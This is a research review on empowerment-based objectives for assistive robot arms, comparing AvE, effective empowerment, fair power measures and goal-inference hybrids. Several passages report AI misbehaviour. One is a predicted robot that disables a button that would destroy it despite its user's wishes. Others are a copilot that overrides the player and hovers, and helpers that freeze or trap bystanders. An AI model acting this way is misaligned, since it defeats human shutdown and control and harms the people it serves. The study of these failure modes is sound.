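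The researchers told participants what to achieve, so none of these experiments tested what happens when a user wants something unusual. Most of the policies' failures were mistakes in execution, such as missing a handle or dropping a pen. Newer models should make these mistakes less often, but better imitation of the demonstrators won't help a user who wants something the demonstrators didn't. For example, someone who drinks through a straw may want the cup held still below their chin. Most demonstrators would have put it on the table, and a more capable policy might do that more reliably.

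Hagenow and colleagues recommend designing future models for interaction from the start, with well-calibrated confidence and a built-in way to request help. This would be most useful if the model could detect when a user wants something unusual and request help then, although it might mistake a tremor for a sign of this.

Users may adapt to the policy. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea, whose owner might settle for coffee more often. If the developer then trained the next policy on records from that home, the owner would appear to like coffee.

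## Can a robot help without guessing what its user wants?

A robot that makes good coffee and bad tea leaves its owner less choice than one that makes both well. This is true whichever drink the owner prefers, so a designer could try to give people more choice without finding out what they want. Several research groups have made this the robot's objective, so that it tries to increase what the user can bring about instead of inferring a goal and helping with it. A bottle missing from the goal set would then do no harm, because the robot wouldn't need a goal set.

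### Measuring what a person can do

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel. A person's actions go in, and the state of the world some time later comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions could carry about the resulting state:

E(s) = max over p(A) of [H(S_T) − H(S_T | A)]

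Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state after the last action, and H is entropy, in bits. The first entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is to someone who doesn't know the actions, and the second measures how uncertain it is to someone who does. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

If moves are deterministic, the second entropy is zero, and the first is highest when every reachable state is equally likely. A person who can reach eight distinguishable states therefore has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a person who can reach two has 1 bit. Noise lowers empowerment. If a user chooses between two cups but the arm goes to the wrong one 10% of the time, their empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

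If an arm brings a random cup whatever the user does, the user has zero bits of empowerment, because their actions make no difference. Empowerment therefore measures the user's agency, but not their sense of agency. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) points out that empowerment reflects what someone can do rather than what they actually do.

### Assistance via Empowerment

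Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to test this idea with real users. They give the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D. If it tries to infer which door a person wants, it may open B when they want C. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person wouldn't fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

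Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, adds the person's empowerment to the robot's reward:

R = R_original + c·E_human

R_original covers anything the robot should do whatever the person's goal is, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

Channel capacity takes too long to compute while a person is using the robot, so Du and colleagues also devised a fast substitute. The software simulates random action sequences from the current state and calculates the variance of the states they lead to. This measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two positions a metre apart have a variance of 2,500 cm², while eight positions in a row, 10 centimetres apart, have a variance of 525 cm². A person who can reach the two positions (1 bit) would therefore score higher than a person who can reach the eight (3 bits). Random disturbances also raise the variance,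 although they lower empowerment.

The first experiment took place on a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who headed straight for a goal whenever the way was clear. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side:

| Helper | Success | Average steps when successful |
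|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them true | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance substitute | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, so neither could make progress. Treating every square as a possible goal didn't solve the problem, because it left the helper too uncertain. A real person would probably complain, so the 55% success rate may be too low. The gap was much smaller when the person started in a corner, where inference with the true goal missing succeeded in 92% of trials.

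In the second experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each made 50 attempts with a software copilot trained with the variance bonus and 50 with one trained without it. The bonus raised their success rate from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001). The copilot trained with the bonus learned to slow and steady the craft, which gave players time to steer, although they lost some control of the sideways thrusters. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

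Both copilots also received a reward for landing in the right place, although they couldn't see where it was. The study therefore shows that empowerment can improve a goal-based reward, but not that it can replace one. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering scores better than landing because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere. A robot arm with the same objective might hold a cup in the air indefinitely.

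The results for unsteady input are more encouraging. A simulated pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 12% of attempts without help, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowering copilot.

### Learning the measure from experience

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator in which to try out random actions. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, removed this requirement by estimating empowerment from recorded experience. They also changed the definition. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that a person's action carries about the future, given how the person and the robot really behave. At each step, the robot's reward is an estimate of

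log₂ [P(future state | current state, person's action) / P(future state | current state)]

If a user is equally likely to ask for any of four cups and always gets the right one, asking raises that cup's probability from 0.25 to 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, which gives a reward of 2 bits. If the arm brings the same cup every time, asking changes nothing, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. To estimate the ratio, the software learns to tell states that followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. It does this once given the person's action and once without it, and the reward is the difference between the two scores.

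Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees people a higher minimum reward, averaged over everything they might want. But the proof assumes that these wants are spread evenly over all possible states, so in a kitchen, a cup on the floor would be as likely a goal as a cup on the table.

With two blocks on the grid, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than a helper that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored 91 with the empowering helper, 69 with a random one and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward function. Because even the random helper easily beat reward inference,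 this comparison is a poor test of whether empowerment is better than competent inference.

Basing the measure on real behaviour would cause problems for an assistive arm. If someone has tea at four every day, their request is perfectly predictable, so it carries no information and the robot gets no reward for fulfilling it. A tremor's jerks, by contrast, are unpredictable, so an arm that copied every one of them could score well. Myers and colleagues assume that the robot can observe the person's actions, but a joystick can't separate intended movements from involuntary ones.

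*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) turns empowerment into a rule for when an assistant should stop. Its programming assistant writes the predictable part of a program and leaves the next decision to the programmer. During training, a language model estimates the probability of each stretch of human-written code, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.

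For a robot arm, a model might give a probability of 0.95 to moving towards the shelf, 0.9 to then opening the gripper, and 0.4 to then taking the left cup. The probability of the sequence falls from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.34 as each action is added. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm would go to the shelf, open its gripper and wait for the user to choose.

Eighteen people tried the programming assistant, and 78% preferred it to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at decision points. A programmer can reject a suggestion before it has any effect, but a robot arm has already moved by the time its user objects. The rule also depends on what people usually do, so the arm might move past a choice that only an unusual user would want.

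### Which options count?

People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want a robot to interfere. On a smaller scale, finishing almost any task closes off options. Landing the spacecraft does this, and so does drinking a cup of tea, because the person can no longer choose when to drink it.

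A designer also has to decide which states count as different. Being able to choose among eight identical mugs counts as 3 bits if the software distinguishes them and 0 bits if it doesn't. Being able to choose whether a glass stays upright or spills counts as 1 bit, the same as being able to choose between tea and coffee. The robot can avoid guessing what its user values only because the designer has already decided, for every user, which differences matter.

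The horizon, or how far ahead the software looks, matters just as much. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the number or variety of states that another agent could reach. In one grid, the helper had to hold down a switch to let the other agent through a door to an apple. In another, the apple was in a dead end, and the helper only had to keep out of the way.

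With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper opened the door and left the dead end clear. With a short horizon, it sometimes blocked the dead end, because an agent in there has few places to go next. In a real home, that could mean blocking the way to the bathroom. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du and colleagues' method with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 and left the dead end clear only at 1, so none worked in both grids.

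Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that channel capacity is the wrong measure because it isn't about attaining goals. They propose a different one:

power = log₂ Σ_g C_g²

C_g is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they wanted it, reduced for delay. The sum covers all the goals a person might have, and the robot doesn't estimate which one they have. Eight goals the person is certain to attain give 3 bits. Eight goals with a 50% chance each give only 1 bit, the same as two certain ones, so the measure is higher when the person can attain goals reliably.

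It also allows for human error. Suppose a user picks from a menu by the Boltzmann model with β = 2, so they are likely but not certain to pick what they want. A menu of two options gives them 0.63 bits, a menu of six gives 1.09 and a menu of twenty gives 0.65. The robot would therefore offer about six options, while a robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as it could. A user with less reliable input (β = 1) would get only two options, which might be a relief but might also exclude the one they wanted.

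In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a user gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the robot asks for one confirmation before doing something irreversible. They also predict that the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because its user would permanently lose its help. A user who no longer wanted the robot might object. These predictions come from mathematical analysis of very small models, and they leave experiments to later work.

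### Other people in the home

A robot can increase its user's options by reducing someone else's. For example, a robot arm might clear a path for a wheelchair by pushing chairs in front of a housemate's door. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They measure it as the bystander's empowerment with a helper that acts at random minus the bystander's empowerment with the trained helper.

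They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander, a helper and some boxes. The helper served only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. This is how often it disempowered the bystander:

| What the helper could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
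| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the helper occupied the bystander's goal, or narrowed a passage and stood in it. Sometimes it did harm by doing nothing, leaving a bystander trapped in a corner that the user had no reason to visit. When the goal-inferring helper could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowering helper seldom did this because its calculation already treated the bystander's movements as random.

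The 27% may be partly due to the comparison with a random helper. If that helper can freeze people, it will sometimes do so, which makes the trained helper look less harmful. The grids were also only five squares wide, so people got in each other's way more than they would in most homes, though a narrow kitchen with a wheelchair in it is similarly cramped.

The simplest remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 grids where the original helper had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

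Equal weights may be unfair to a disabled user, who often has fewer options to begin with. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives more weight to whoever has least:

combined power = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−I_h)

I_h is the power of person h, and this version uses a moderate setting for how much inequality matters. Suppose the user has 1 bit of power and a housemate has 3. Shifting one bit from the housemate to the user leaves the sum at 4 but raises the combined power from 0.68 to 1. The robot would therefore shift power from the housemate to the user until both had the same amount. The housemate might reasonably object, and no formula can settle whether they would be right.

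### Combining empowerment with goal inference

When the goal is known, helping with it directly is faster. In the grid with the person in the centre, the empowering helper took almost twice as many steps as one that inferred the goal from a short, correct list. Du and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches. They noticed that when the goal-inferring helper had put a block on the goal, switching it to empowerment would have made it move the block away.

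In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a hybrid of this sort to help with chores such as setting a table in simulated homes. The helper keeps 20 guesses about the person's goal and looks for steps that many of them share. A step's value is roughly the probability that the person needs it multiplied by the time it would save, minus the helper's effort and any mess.

For example, the person may be equally likely to want plates on the kitchen table or the coffee table. If putting them on the kitchen table would save 12 moves when that is the right table and none otherwise, the expected saving is 6 moves. If handing them to the person would save 8 moves whichever table they want, the helper hands them over. Once it has worked out which table the person wants, it can take the plates there itself.

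This hybrid outperformed all the practical alternatives. One of them, based on empowerment, saved little time, but it wasn't a full test of empowerment because it chose the step most common among randomly sampled goals and never calculated a channel capacity. Ten people later controlled the main character, and the hybrid helped them about as much as it had helped the simulated person. They didn't try the empowerment version.

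Better goal inference also weakens the case for doing without it, because a robot gains less by ignoring goals when fewer are missing from its list. The language model in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* generates goals that no engineer listed, and on a physical arm the system inferred users' goals more accurately than Casper did with the same language model.

A hybrid needs a rule for when to act on its guess. A rule that helps with the likeliest goal when its probability is high, and preserves options otherwise, fails for the missing bottle. The software would assign the cup a high probability and stop preserving options just when the user needed them.

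A safer robot would use Zurek and colleagues' test for unknown goals and preserve options when no listed goal fits. If the test mistook a tremor for an unknown goal, the user might then get help steadying the arm instead of losing all help. Players of Lunar Lander got similar help steadying the craft.

Heitzig and Potham describe a more gradual combination. The robot starts with equal weights on all possible goals and shifts weight towards the likelier ones as it learns. The designer can set how quickly it learns and forgets. If the weights never reach zero, even unlikely goals keep some protection.

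### From grid squares to a robot arm

Researchers have tested empowerment in grids, games, simulated homes and a code editor. None of these experiments used a physical robot arm or focused on people with motor impairments. Steadying is the benefit most likely to carry over to such an arm, because keeping a spoon level is similar to keeping a spacecraft upright, and the user still decides where the spoon goes.

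Other parts will be harder to transfer. Ten random simulations per step were enough for a spacecraft with six possible actions. An arm has seven joints and can tip over the objects around it, so it would need many more simulations and a good model of contact. Myers and colleagues' method doesn't need such a model, but it learns by trial and error alongside the person, which is hard to accept when the arm is holding a fork near someone's face.

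Sharing control of a robot arm differs from clearing someone's path on the grid, where the person and the helper had separate bodies. A joystick user acts through the robot, so the robot's objective also determines how much of the steering it should do, and that amount depends on the horizon.

Suppose a user with only a joystick can move the robot's hand in any of eight directions in the next second but can reach only two objects in the next minute. With an arm that fetches whatever they select, they can get any of eight objects within a minute, but once they have chosen, they can't influence what happens in the next second. The joystick therefore gives the user more choice over one second (3 bits versus 0), while the fetching arm gives more over one minute (3 bits versus 1). The designer sets the level of autonomy by choosing which time horizon to use. Neither measurement includes how much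 the user enjoys steering.

The user's input device also limits what the robot can achieve. Someone with a single switch, who can press it or not at each of three prompts, can send only eight different messages. Their empowerment over that period can't exceed 3 bits, however capable the arm is. The robot can still decide which eight outcomes those messages produce. Eight different places to put down an empty cup give the user as much empowerment as eight different meals, so picking a useful set still requires some idea of what the user wants.
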